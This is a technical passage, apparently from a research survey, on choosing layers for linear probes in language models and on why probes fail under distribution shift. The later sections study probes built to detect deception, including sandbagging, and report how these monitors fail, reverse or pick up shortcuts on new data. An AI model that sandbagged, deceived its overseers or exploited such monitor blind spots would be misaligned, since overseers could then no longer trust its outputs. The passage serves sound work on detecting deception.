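A measure that ignores labels ranks layers the same way for every property of the same texts. Li and Subramani's probes for a word's dictionary form became much less accurate in deeper layers, but their probes for its inflection did not, so no single ranking can suit both. A property can also depend on a direction with so little variance that the direction hardly affects entropy or effective rank.

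These measures also change under transformations that do not affect what a linear probe can predict. If an experimenter centres each layer's activations and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, then with enough data the effective rank equals the full width at every layer and can no longer be used to rank them. An unpenalised linear probe can still make exactly the same predictions as before, because it can undo the rescaling in its weights.

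A detector needs a layer that is good for one property, while a layer that is good on average may be enough for a general search index built without labels. The usual defense of general measures is that they can still find layers that do well on average. Garrido and colleagues found that effective rank predicted the accuracy of image models on both the training dataset and new ones. But they compared different training runs of the same method, not layers, and warned against wider comparisons. They also describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy.

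Computing a measure separately for each class requires labels. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, did this for human-written and machine-written texts in Llama 3 8B, but not to select a layer. The activations for machine-written texts had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension, and were more concentrated along one direction. Quaremba and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why a linear probe can separate the two kinds of text. But a difference in the shape of two classes' activations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a probe to separate them, because separation also depends on how far apart their centres are.

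Detection used every layer, either by averaging the scores of separate probes or by joining the layers' vectors. These probes came close to their best performance with 10 to 100 labelled texts, so having few labels may not always be a reason to avoid fitting them.

### Sample size and width

The effective rank of N activations with D coordinates can't exceed the smaller of N and D. With 200 texts it is at most 200, even if the model's vectors have 2,048 coordinates. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 samples. The entropy of a prompt with T tokens is at most ln T, so longer prompts tend to have higher entropy. Skean and colleagues found that repeating tokens lowers entropy in the middle layers.

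Using the same texts at every layer removes some of these problems, and the residual stream has the same width at every layer of a model. A comparison between the residual stream and the feedforward activation, which is four times as wide in Llama 3.2 1B, would be harder to interpret.

TwoNN also fails if two activations are identical, because r₁ is then zero. Identical activations are common at layer 0 for texts that end with the same token. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, TwoNN and a related estimator agreed at every layer except layer 0.

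### What intrinsic-dimension estimates measure

Similar estimates for models of different widths don't necessarily mean that their true dimensions are similar. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that common estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it increases. They also argue that the estimates don't follow the true dimension from layer to layer, even allowing for a constant error.

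Their argument starts from the fact that nearly every operation in a neural network can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Such an operation can flatten a sheet into a line but can't turn a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet TwoNN and similar estimates of it rise in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

This argument is weaker for last-token activations, which these experiments used. Attention adds information from other tokens, so the last token's vector can vary in more ways at a later layer even if the dimension of all the tokens' vectors together does not rise. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument avoids this problem. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts can be listed one by one, and their activations form a set of separate points, which by the formal definition has dimension zero at every layer.

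Schulte and Rügamer also examined why the estimates rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so the ratios between them move towards 1, which raises the estimate. The estimates also rise and fall with the entropy of the activations, so may mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread across directions. They accept that the pattern is real, since it appears in many separately trained models, but not that it shows intrinsic dimension.

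It is reasonable to judge FEPoID only by whether it finds a good layer, whatever it measures. But then the experiments are its only support, and they don't show that intrinsic dimension is needed. Choosing the layer with the highest estimate did much worse than choosing the first peak of the same estimates, so most of FEPoID's advantage came from preferring an earlier peak. The first peak of entropy or a fixed depth of 60% might work equally well, but Wang and colleagues' comparison of criteria includes neither.

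### Whether to skip the sweep in a small model

None of these measures should replace a sweep in a small model when labels are available. The final probe needs labels anyway, and cross-validation can use the same ones to choose the layer. The measures also save little time. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues needed about 10 seconds to estimate intrinsic dimension and 30 seconds to train and validate a probe at every layer. Effective rank took 27 seconds, and curvature took longer than the sweep, at 45 seconds. A sweep of linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B should be faster still, because the model has half as many layers and half the width, and linear probes are faster to fit than the small neural networks in that test.

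With only a few dozen labels, a sweep may be too noisy to distinguish the layers. FEPoID could be more useful then because its choice doesn't depend on labels, but it was tested with probes trained on 7,200 to 9,000 examples. A fixed depth is simpler, and FEPoID is worth computing as a check on it. If the two methods choose different layers, the experimenter can use the few labels to compare those two layers instead of all 17.

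Effective rank is also useful for finding faults. If it drops suddenly at the last layer, the activations there may share one dominant direction, as they do in the smallest Pythia models. In that case, the experimenter should centre them before fitting a probe.

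## Choosing a layer that works on new data

The selection methods described so far, from layer sweeps to FEPoID, compare layers using one kind of text at a time. A detector usually runs on text that differs from its training data in topic, style or format. Layers that perform equally well on text like the training data can perform very differently on this new text, and finding those differences requires data from several sources.

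### The transfer matrix

Suppose an experimenter has several datasets with the same kind of label, such as true and false statements from different sources. The test has four steps, repeated at every layer:

1. Split each dataset into a training part and a test part.
2. Train one probe per dataset, on equal numbers of examples.
3. Test each probe on the test part of every dataset, including its own.
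4. Enter the scores in a matrix with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset.

For four datasets and 17 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, counting layer 0, this means 68 probes and 272 scores, all from cached activations.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, built such a matrix for styles of writing. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles. Linear probes then had to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC over Gemma-2-2B and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions that no probe had trained on:

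| Training style | Test: textbook | Test: patient | Test: clinical note | Test: colloquial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Colloquial | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

Let A(s, t) be the AUROC of a probe trained on source s and tested on target t. Two numbers summarise how well it transfers:

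transfer gap = A(s, s) − A(s, t)

recovered share = (A(s, t) − 0.5) / (A(t, t) − 0.5)

The textbook probe has a transfer gap of 0.149 on clinical notes. A probe trained on clinical notes reaches only 0.684 there, so 0.096 of the gap comes from the notes being harder and 0.053 from a failure to transfer. The textbook probe achieves 71% (0.131/0.184) of that probe's lead over chance. In the other direction, the transfer gap is negative (−0.047) because textbook prose is easier, but the probe trained on notes achieves only about 82% of the textbook probe's lead over chance.

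The recovered share becomes unstable when the target-trained probe is close to chance. If that probe scores 0.52, a difference of 0.01 changes the share by 50 percentage points.

All styles of one question count as one source item when the data is split. Mishra and colleagues tested the textbook probe on rewrites of all 500 questions, including those it was trained on, and found an average gap of 0.053. The average gap was 0.095 on the held-out questions alone.

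### Good ranking with a bad threshold

AUROC measures only the ranking, so the matrix should also record accuracy at a threshold set on the source data. Suppose that two true statements score 3 and 1 on familiar text, two false ones score −1 and −2, and the threshold is 0. Accuracy is 100% and the AUROC is 1. Now suppose that a new style of writing adds the same vector d to every activation. Each score becomes

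w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

If w·d is 4, the scores are 7, 5, 3 and 2. The ranking hasn't changed and the AUROC is still 1, but the probe now classifies all four statements as true, so accuracy falls to 50%. Moving the threshold to 4 would bring it back to 100%.

Something like this happened to the textbook probe on Llama-3-8B. The best threshold on its output probability was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial messages. These correspond to pre-sigmoid scores of about 0.6, 3.5, at least 5.3, and −3.2. The exact values are noisy because Mishra and colleagues chose each threshold on the same 200 test examples that they scored. The AUROC in the three other styles was 0.68 to 0.73, so the probe kept much of its ranking ability even though the best threshold changed a lot.

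A threshold can also transfer well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains small neural networks as probes to predict whether a model will solve a maths problem, so that the model can stop early on problems it is predicted to fail. It sets the threshold using held-out problems from the training dataset. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse.

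### Five levels of shift in ProbeDrift

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues compared layers under shift on a larger scale in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). Their framework, ProbeDrift, covers probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They trained over 2,000 such probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the test datasets contain questions and two contain texts to summarise.

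The training set always has 1,800 examples, but it comes from five different kinds of source. For a question-answering test set, these are:

- the same dataset;
- nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries;
- one other question-answering dataset;
- three summarisation datasets;
- one summarisation dataset.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are discarded:

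PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

where each area lies under the curve of average quality against the share of answers discarded. A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random.

The main probe is a small neural network that reads the average activation of the answer's tokens. The table gives its PRR for Llama-3.1-8B on the three datasets with short answers, along with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which needs no training:

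| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe did better with three summarisation datasets than with one question-answering dataset, although Stacey and colleagues present the five levels as increasingly distant. They acknowledge that their levels mix several factors, including data diversity and answer length.

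On short answers, only one of the 11 methods tested beat the model's own output probability under any shift. That method, which already uses the probability as one of its inputs, scored 0.59 against 0.57 at the mildest level of shift in Llama. The output probability is therefore worth including as a baseline when training a probe for correctness.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two signals in a hybrid that gives the probe and the output probability equal weight for examples close to the training data. The probe's weight falls as examples get further away, and reaches zero once an example is further out than half the training examples. In Llama the hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 at the mildest shift and 0.57 at the other levels, where it was effectively the output probability alone.

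To compare layers, they used three of the datasets and two kinds of shift: training on the nine other datasets, and training on several datasets from the other task. Averaged over both shifts and both models, the PRR was 0.27 for the middle layer and 0.06 for the last. On familiar data the two were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.52. A finer sweep covered six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters:

| Layer | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
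|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before the middle | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before the middle | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 after the middle | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after the middle | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Starting four layers before the middle, scores on familiar data stay within 0.04 of each other. Over the same layers, probes trained on the other task score between 0.05 and 0.20. The earliest layers in the table are poor choices even for familiar data.

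The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, is an exception. Its middle layer scored only 0.09 and 0.03 under the two shifts, below the last layer's 0.22 and 0.11. The best layer, eight layers after the middle, scored 0.34 and 0.20. It is about 72% of the way through the model, close to the 75% at which Wu and Wei's truth probes peaked in the same model family and size. It was also the best layer on familiar data, so for a small model it is better to search a range of middle layers than to use only the exact halfway point.

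Most of these results come from a single random seed, which is a particular problem for the last layer. On one dataset, a last-layer probe trained on the other task scored −0.33 with the reported seed but −0.02 on average over five seeds. The negative scores in the first table may reflect the choice of seed rather than a true reversal. The middle layer still did much better on that dataset, averaging 0.29.

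### Tokens, fitting and labels under shift

Averaging the answer's tokens and using only the last one also gave similar results on familiar data, scoring 0.58 and 0.57. After training on the other task, however, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09, below the 0.20 for a randomly chosen answer token. Averaging had no advantage under the milder shift, where both methods scored 0.27 across the six models after training on the nine other datasets. Averaging over the prompt as well as the answer gave poor results everywhere.

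When Stacey and colleagues trained linear probes by gradient descent, the probes transferred about as well as the small neural network, scoring 0.24 and 0.26 under the two shifts. An exact least-squares fit with no penalty, which can match all 1,800 training labels, including any noise in them, scored 0.12 and 0.05. Adding a ridge penalty raised the scores only to 0.17 and 0.11, though a different penalty strength might have done better.

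On long answers, nearly every method scored close to chance under shift, including the model's own probability. The labels, which came from an automatic measure of factual consistency, were part of the problem. When a language model judged the answers instead, for both training and testing, the middle-layer probe in Llama scored 0.31 and 0.46 under the two shifts on a set of biomedical questions, compared with 0.04 and 0.19 with the original labels.

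### Truth probes that reverse in early layers

At some layers, a probe that is almost perfect on one dataset gets almost every ranking wrong on another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", using the residual stream at the final full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without negation from layer 4 onwards. At layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

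The explanation builds on earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, who described two truth-related directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

h = τg + τp·q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction that flips with negation. For these sentences, τp has a simple meaning: it is 1 if the city really is in the country named, and −1 if it isn't.

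On ordinary statements p is always 1, so h = τ(g + q), and the data cannot show which of the two directions matters. A mass-mean probe points along g + q. If g and q are at right angles, its score on a negated statement is

(g + q)·τ(g − q) = τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

The ranking is correct when g is longer than q and reversed when q is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, g explained about 10% and q about 38%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 g explained more than q.

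A sweep on ordinary statements can't detect this, because the scores are nearly perfect on both sides of the change. Taking the earliest layer within one standard error of the best would make the problem worse, since it would probably select a layer near 4. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a similar rule, selecting the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. This avoids using the test sets to choose the layer, but the chosen layer may still work only on text like the training data.

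Transfer was still sometimes poor at later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the recovered share was only 22%. Probes trained on bare statements also sometimes did much worse when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, and the size of the drop depended on the layer. An experimenter who plans to change the prompt template should therefore add the new template to the matrix as another column.

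In the study's two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 3B, probes transferred well between ordinary, negated and combined statements at the later layers compared, but poorly to counting.

Some earlier studies chose the layer by comparing the variance between classes with the variance within them:

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

where μ is the overall mean activation and the other terms are the means and variances of the two classes. This needs labels but no trained probe. Poulis and colleagues found that R peaked at different layers for different tasks, so a peak on the source data is a weak guide to the best layer for another task.

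### Choosing with and without target labels

Published transfer gaps depend on how the researchers chose the layer. Mishra and colleagues compared three rules for the probe trained on textbook prose:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Labels it needs | Mean gap, four models | Gap, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each style separately | All four styles | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| One layer with the best average over styles | All four styles | 0.080 | 0.049 |
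| Best layer for textbook prose | Textbook only | 0.160 | 0.177 |

Closing the gap of 0.095 requires target labels. Mishra and colleagues found the best layer for clinical notes by scoring every candidate layer on labelled clinical notes and keeping the highest result. Someone who has only textbook questions can't compute those scores, so they can't know which layer to use. The scores behind the gap also partly reflect luck, because they come from picking the best of many layers.

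The third rule uses no information about the other styles, so 0.160 is the more realistic estimate for a detector that has to work on an unseen style. Losing the target labels affected the smallest model most. Its gap nearly tripled, while the gap for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.104 to 0.148.

The second rule has the smallest gap, but it isn't the most accurate. Choosing a layer separately for each style gives a score at least as high on every style. Using one shared layer lowers the textbook score more than the others, which shrinks the gap. A table of gaps should therefore always include the scores.

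These experiments are also evidence against generally preferring middle layers. Probes worked best, and about equally well, in roughly the upper half of each network. On clinical notes and colloquial messages, the middle layers often did worse than both earlier and later layers. The prompts asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No", and the probes read the last token of the question, so the property was closely tied to what the model was about to write. This may explain why probes could still detect it in the late layers.

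Under every rule, the gap between styles was smaller than the same probes' drop of 0.21 on questions from a different medical exam.

### Depth and shift in image models

Results from vision are often cited in favour of middle layers, but "shift" in these results can mean either a difference between the network's training data and the probe's data, or a difference between the probe's own training and test data. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the first meaning, and its probes are trained and tested on images from the same dataset. The researchers probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 datasets, ranging from flowers to photographs with added noise. The last layers were about as good as any on flowers, but on noisy photographs accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then fell. After the researchers fine-tuned the network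 on each dataset, the last layer became the best.

This suggests that late layers suit the data a network was trained on, though the ordering of the datasets is open to question. The researchers had no direct measure of shift, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, which also depends on how difficult each dataset is.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained linear probes on an image classifier's original training images and tested them on data with a different mix of groups, which is the kind of shift that matters for a transfer matrix. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land. Using the best earlier layer instead of the last one raised this score from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0%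 to 82.0% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

Those gains come from convolutional networks. The advantage was generally smaller in vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to a language model's, and was about one percentage point in one comparison on images with added noise or blur. The classifiers had also been trained on the same images and labels as the probes, so their last layers could have specialised in the training set's shortcuts. A language model has usually not been trained on the probe's labels.

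Uselis and Oh call their setting "zero-shot" because they trained the probes only on familiar images, but they chose the layer using labelled validation data from the shifted distribution. The best layer differed between datasets, so this data was useful for choosing it. Their result therefore shows that a better layer exists and that labelled examples from the shifted distribution can identify it.

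### Holding out a whole dataset

An experimenter without target labels can imitate the shift to new data by holding out one source dataset at a time. At each layer, they train a probe on the other source datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. They then train the final probe on all the source datasets, using the layer with the best average score. The final test needs a dataset that wasn't used in this search. With four source datasets and 17 layers, the search takes 68 fits, the same number as the transfer matrix.

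No study described here directly compares this rule with ordinary cross-validation, but the rule can reveal failures that cross-validation on one dataset cannot. For example, layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B would have scored close to 0 on negated statements if those had been one of the held-out datasets. The held-out data should differ from the rest in the way the target is likely to differ, so holding out another collection of English prose is not enough for a detector meant for source code.

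Someone with only one dataset can hold out a topic or a sentence template, or make a second dataset by negating or rewriting the test items. These are milder shifts than a new source, but better than none. If neither is possible and many layers tie, a layer well inside the plateau seems safer than the earliest one. This advice rests mainly on the negation results, and nobody has tested it as a general rule.

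Accuracy on a single held-out dataset is a noisy basis for choosing a layer. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. The ranking of probe designs also changed from one dataset to the next. With three held-out datasets and a standard deviation of 0.28, the standard error of the average accuracy would be 0.16, far larger than most differences between layers.

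Comparing layers within each dataset removes much of this noise. Suppose one layer scores 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on three held-out datasets, and another scores 0.64, 0.78 and 0.93. The datasets differ greatly in difficulty, but the second layer leads by 0.03 or 0.04 on each. The rule of taking the earliest layer within one standard error can still be useful if the standard error comes from these differences.

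Sometimes no layer is consistently best. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven text-embedding models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters to predict language learners' proficiency from nine collections of essays in seven languages. They scored the probes with weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the assigned proficiency levels and is 0 at chance. When training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, the probes averaged 0.587 and the middle layers were best. On a collection left out of training, the average fell to 0.379, and the model with the best score changed irregularly from layer to layer. The probes' advantage over a classifier that used only essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. When held-out scores are low at every layer and no layer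 is consistently best, changing the layer is unlikely to fix the probe, and the problem is more likely to be in the training data.

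## Why probes fail on new data, and what helps

Deception probes can score much lower on new data. One experiment used three sets of honest and deceptive responses generated by Llama-3.3-70B, covering role-play, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The experiment ran these responses through five smaller models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B). Linear probes then classified each response from its average activation at 27.5% of the model's depth.

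On held-out responses from their own dataset, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. The lowest scores came from the five tests of role-play probes on sandbagging, where AUROC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273 and was 0.205 in Llama 3.2 1B. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52.

### What a reversed ranking means

The five sandbagging results are at least 14 standard errors below chance. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the same probes would then have scored 0.73 to 0.84. The activations did separate honest from deceptive responses along the probe's direction, but in the opposite order to the one the probe was trained to give.

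A toy case shows how this can happen. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation measures deception and another measures informal style. Deceptive role-play responses differ from honest ones by (1, 3) on average, so a mass-mean probe has the weights (1, 3). If deceptive sandbagging responses differ from honest ones by (1, −1), the difference in average score is

(1, 3)·(1, −1) = 1 − 3 = −2

The deception coordinate still moves the probe's score in the right direction, but style has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Reversing the probe would help on this dataset, but an experimenter needs labels from the new data to know that.

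The reversal also depends on the set-up. In Llama 3.2 3B, averaging only the last four tokens of each response, and refitting the probe to match, raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221 to 0.577. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the same role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. Their probe at layer 15 had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the first test, which used a layer near 9. They also fitted the probe differently, so the layer may not explain the whole difference.

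Probes did much better on the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Its probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of unrelated chats. Model size may explain part of the gap, but the smaller models were also processing text that another model wrote.

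### Better transfer for truth probes

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) reports more encouraging results for Llama-2-13b-chat on 18 datasets, including statements about cities, reading-comprehension questions and film reviews. The study trained about 1,500 probes by combining eight fitting methods, 18 training datasets and ten layers. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained on the target dataset. The best, a mass-mean probe trained at layer 21 on questions about the topic of a text, recovered about 92% on average.

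Some of the difference from the deception test comes from how success is measured. Recovered accuracy is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the target, with no correction for chance. If the target-trained probe gets 90% of two-choice questions right, guessing recovers 56%, and a transferred probe needs only 72% accuracy to recover 80%. The recovered share used for the transfer matrix subtracts chance, so the same transferred probe would score 55%.

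Scoring was also easier on most datasets because the probe only had to score a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question, so anything the two answers shared, such as topic or format, cancelled out. The deception test compared responses to different questions. The truth datasets also came from three earlier papers, each with its own prompt formats, and formed three clusters in the transfer results. A reply to the report describes experiments in which truth probes transferred better in larger LLaMA-2 models.

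### Four causes and their tests

A probe can do badly on new data for four reasons. The best first test is to train a second probe on the new data, using the same layer, site and pooling rule, and score both probes on the same held-out examples.

| Cause | Old probe's AUROC on new data | Retrained probe | Identifying test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old probe learned a feature that only accompanied the label | Low or reversed | Works | Its scores follow the feature when the label stays the same |
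| The property lies along another direction | Low or reversed | Works | The failure remains after balancing such features in both datasets |
| The scores moved but kept their order | Still good | Works | A new threshold restores accuracy |
| The property is not readable from the new data | Near chance | Fails | More labels, and more accurate ones, do not help |

Several causes can occur together. In the deception test, probes trained on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging responses, which rules out the last cause. A change of threshold can't explain a reversed ranking either, so only the first two causes remain.

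### A feature that only accompanied the label

In the sandbagging data, the test a question came from is enough to predict the label with an AUROC of 0.946. One test covers general knowledge and the other hazardous knowledge, so a probe could do well by detecting the topic, though nobody has shown that these probes did.

In Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's language-proficiency study, the probes' average weighted kappa fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on essay collections left out of training. Proficiency levels were spread unevenly across the nine collections. Only two of the 806 Italian essays were above level B1, and only one of the 488 English essays by French speakers was below it. The published counts imply that a rule using only an essay's collection, and giving every essay that collection's average level, would have a kappa of about 0.28 on all the collections combined but 0 within any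 single one.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Averaged over layers and probe types, kappa on unseen collections was 0.384 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.352 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Shortcuts probably do not account for the whole drop. Kappa tends to be lower in a collection that covers few levels, and the length-based baseline also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. The collections used different rating methods, so essays with the same label may have differed in quality. Training a probe within each collection would show how much of the drop comes from these differences.

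A more direct test uses examples in which the suspected feature and the label disagree. XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters beat the best text-only classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A badly placed threshold may have caused some of these false alarms, but the probes seem to have responded to alarming language as well as to harm.

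Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset used to test detectors of made-up content (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*). After they controlled for it, the leading detectors did no better than linear probes. All the methods they tested performed close to chance on new data.

### Another direction

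The truth probes that reversed on negated statements are the best-understood example of this cause. They relied on two directions, one of which flips with negation. Deception may also involve several directions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a single general probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound because it requires choosing the probes after seeing the results.

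Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. A single direction had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar concluded that probes failed to transfer between domains because of the geometry of the activations, not because different domains had different best layers.

To test whether a probe fails because the model represents the label along different directions in two datasets, an experimenter can balance length, format and topic across the labels in both datasets, then train a probe on each. If each probe works on its own dataset but not on the other, the directions probably differ. The test is never conclusive, because the labels may still correlate with a feature the experimenter has not noticed.

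### Scores that moved

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, distinguished errors caused by a bad threshold from errors caused by a bad ranking of examples. They probed SmolVLM2-2.2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which take images as well as text, for unsafe requests. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on one benchmark and applied them to another. In one direction of transfer, the false-alarm rate rose to between 55 and 80%. New thresholds, set on harmless examples from the target benchmark, lowered it to between 4.2 and 5.1%. They measured that lower rate on the same examples they used to set the thresholds, so the rate on new examples would vary more.

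However, the transferred probes missed most unsafe requests even after the correction. They caught only 6 to 14%, and random scores would have caught 5%. The best possible thresholds would have raised this to no more than 15%. The ranking had failed as well as the threshold. The transferred probes' AUROC was 0.48 to 0.67 (0.48 to 0.56 for the small model), compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the target.

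### A property that cannot be read

A retrained probe can also fail because its labels are poor. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) probes for a quality signal that the model's confidence does not explain. The table gives the partial correlation between the probe and this signal for four small models. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, while C4 contains more varied web pages.

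| Model | Trained and tested on WikiText | Trained on WikiText, tested on C4 | Trained and tested on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Llama 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |

The probes trained on C4 were close to useless, even though the probes trained on WikiText picked up some of the signal on C4. The paper attributes this to noisier training labels on C4. An experimenter should therefore check the labels, and whether more labels help, before concluding that a property is unreadable.

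Even a well-trained linear probe can miss information in a model's activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, it can represent a concept linearly even though a linear probe can't read it. They add that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts because a fixed encoder only approximates the right latents. In earlier tests, probes that used sparse autoencoders also held up poorly under distribution shift.

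### Keeping a few principal components

If a probe relies on features specific to its training data, removing those features may help. Yoo and Skapars tried this, training only on role-play data. They standardised the activations, found the 100 principal components with the most variance, and trained a logistic regression on a small subset of them. They compared two ways of choosing the subset.

A greedy search, which needs target labels, added whichever component most improved AUROC on the target dataset and stopped after eight to 15 components on average. The other method used a language model instead of target labels. For each component, the model read the eight training texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well it was likely to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top observed rating twice.

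| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the information was readable in both datasets. Choosing components by description closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The simpler rules of keeping the components with the most variance, or those that the role-play probe weighted most, worked poorly on these datasets.

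The greedy result is weaker evidence of a general deception signal than it looks. About half of any irrelevant components will have the right sign for the target by chance, and a search that uses target labels can select them. Selecting components by description avoids this problem. But all these results come from one training dataset and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody has shown that the method works on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

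### Covering more kinds of text

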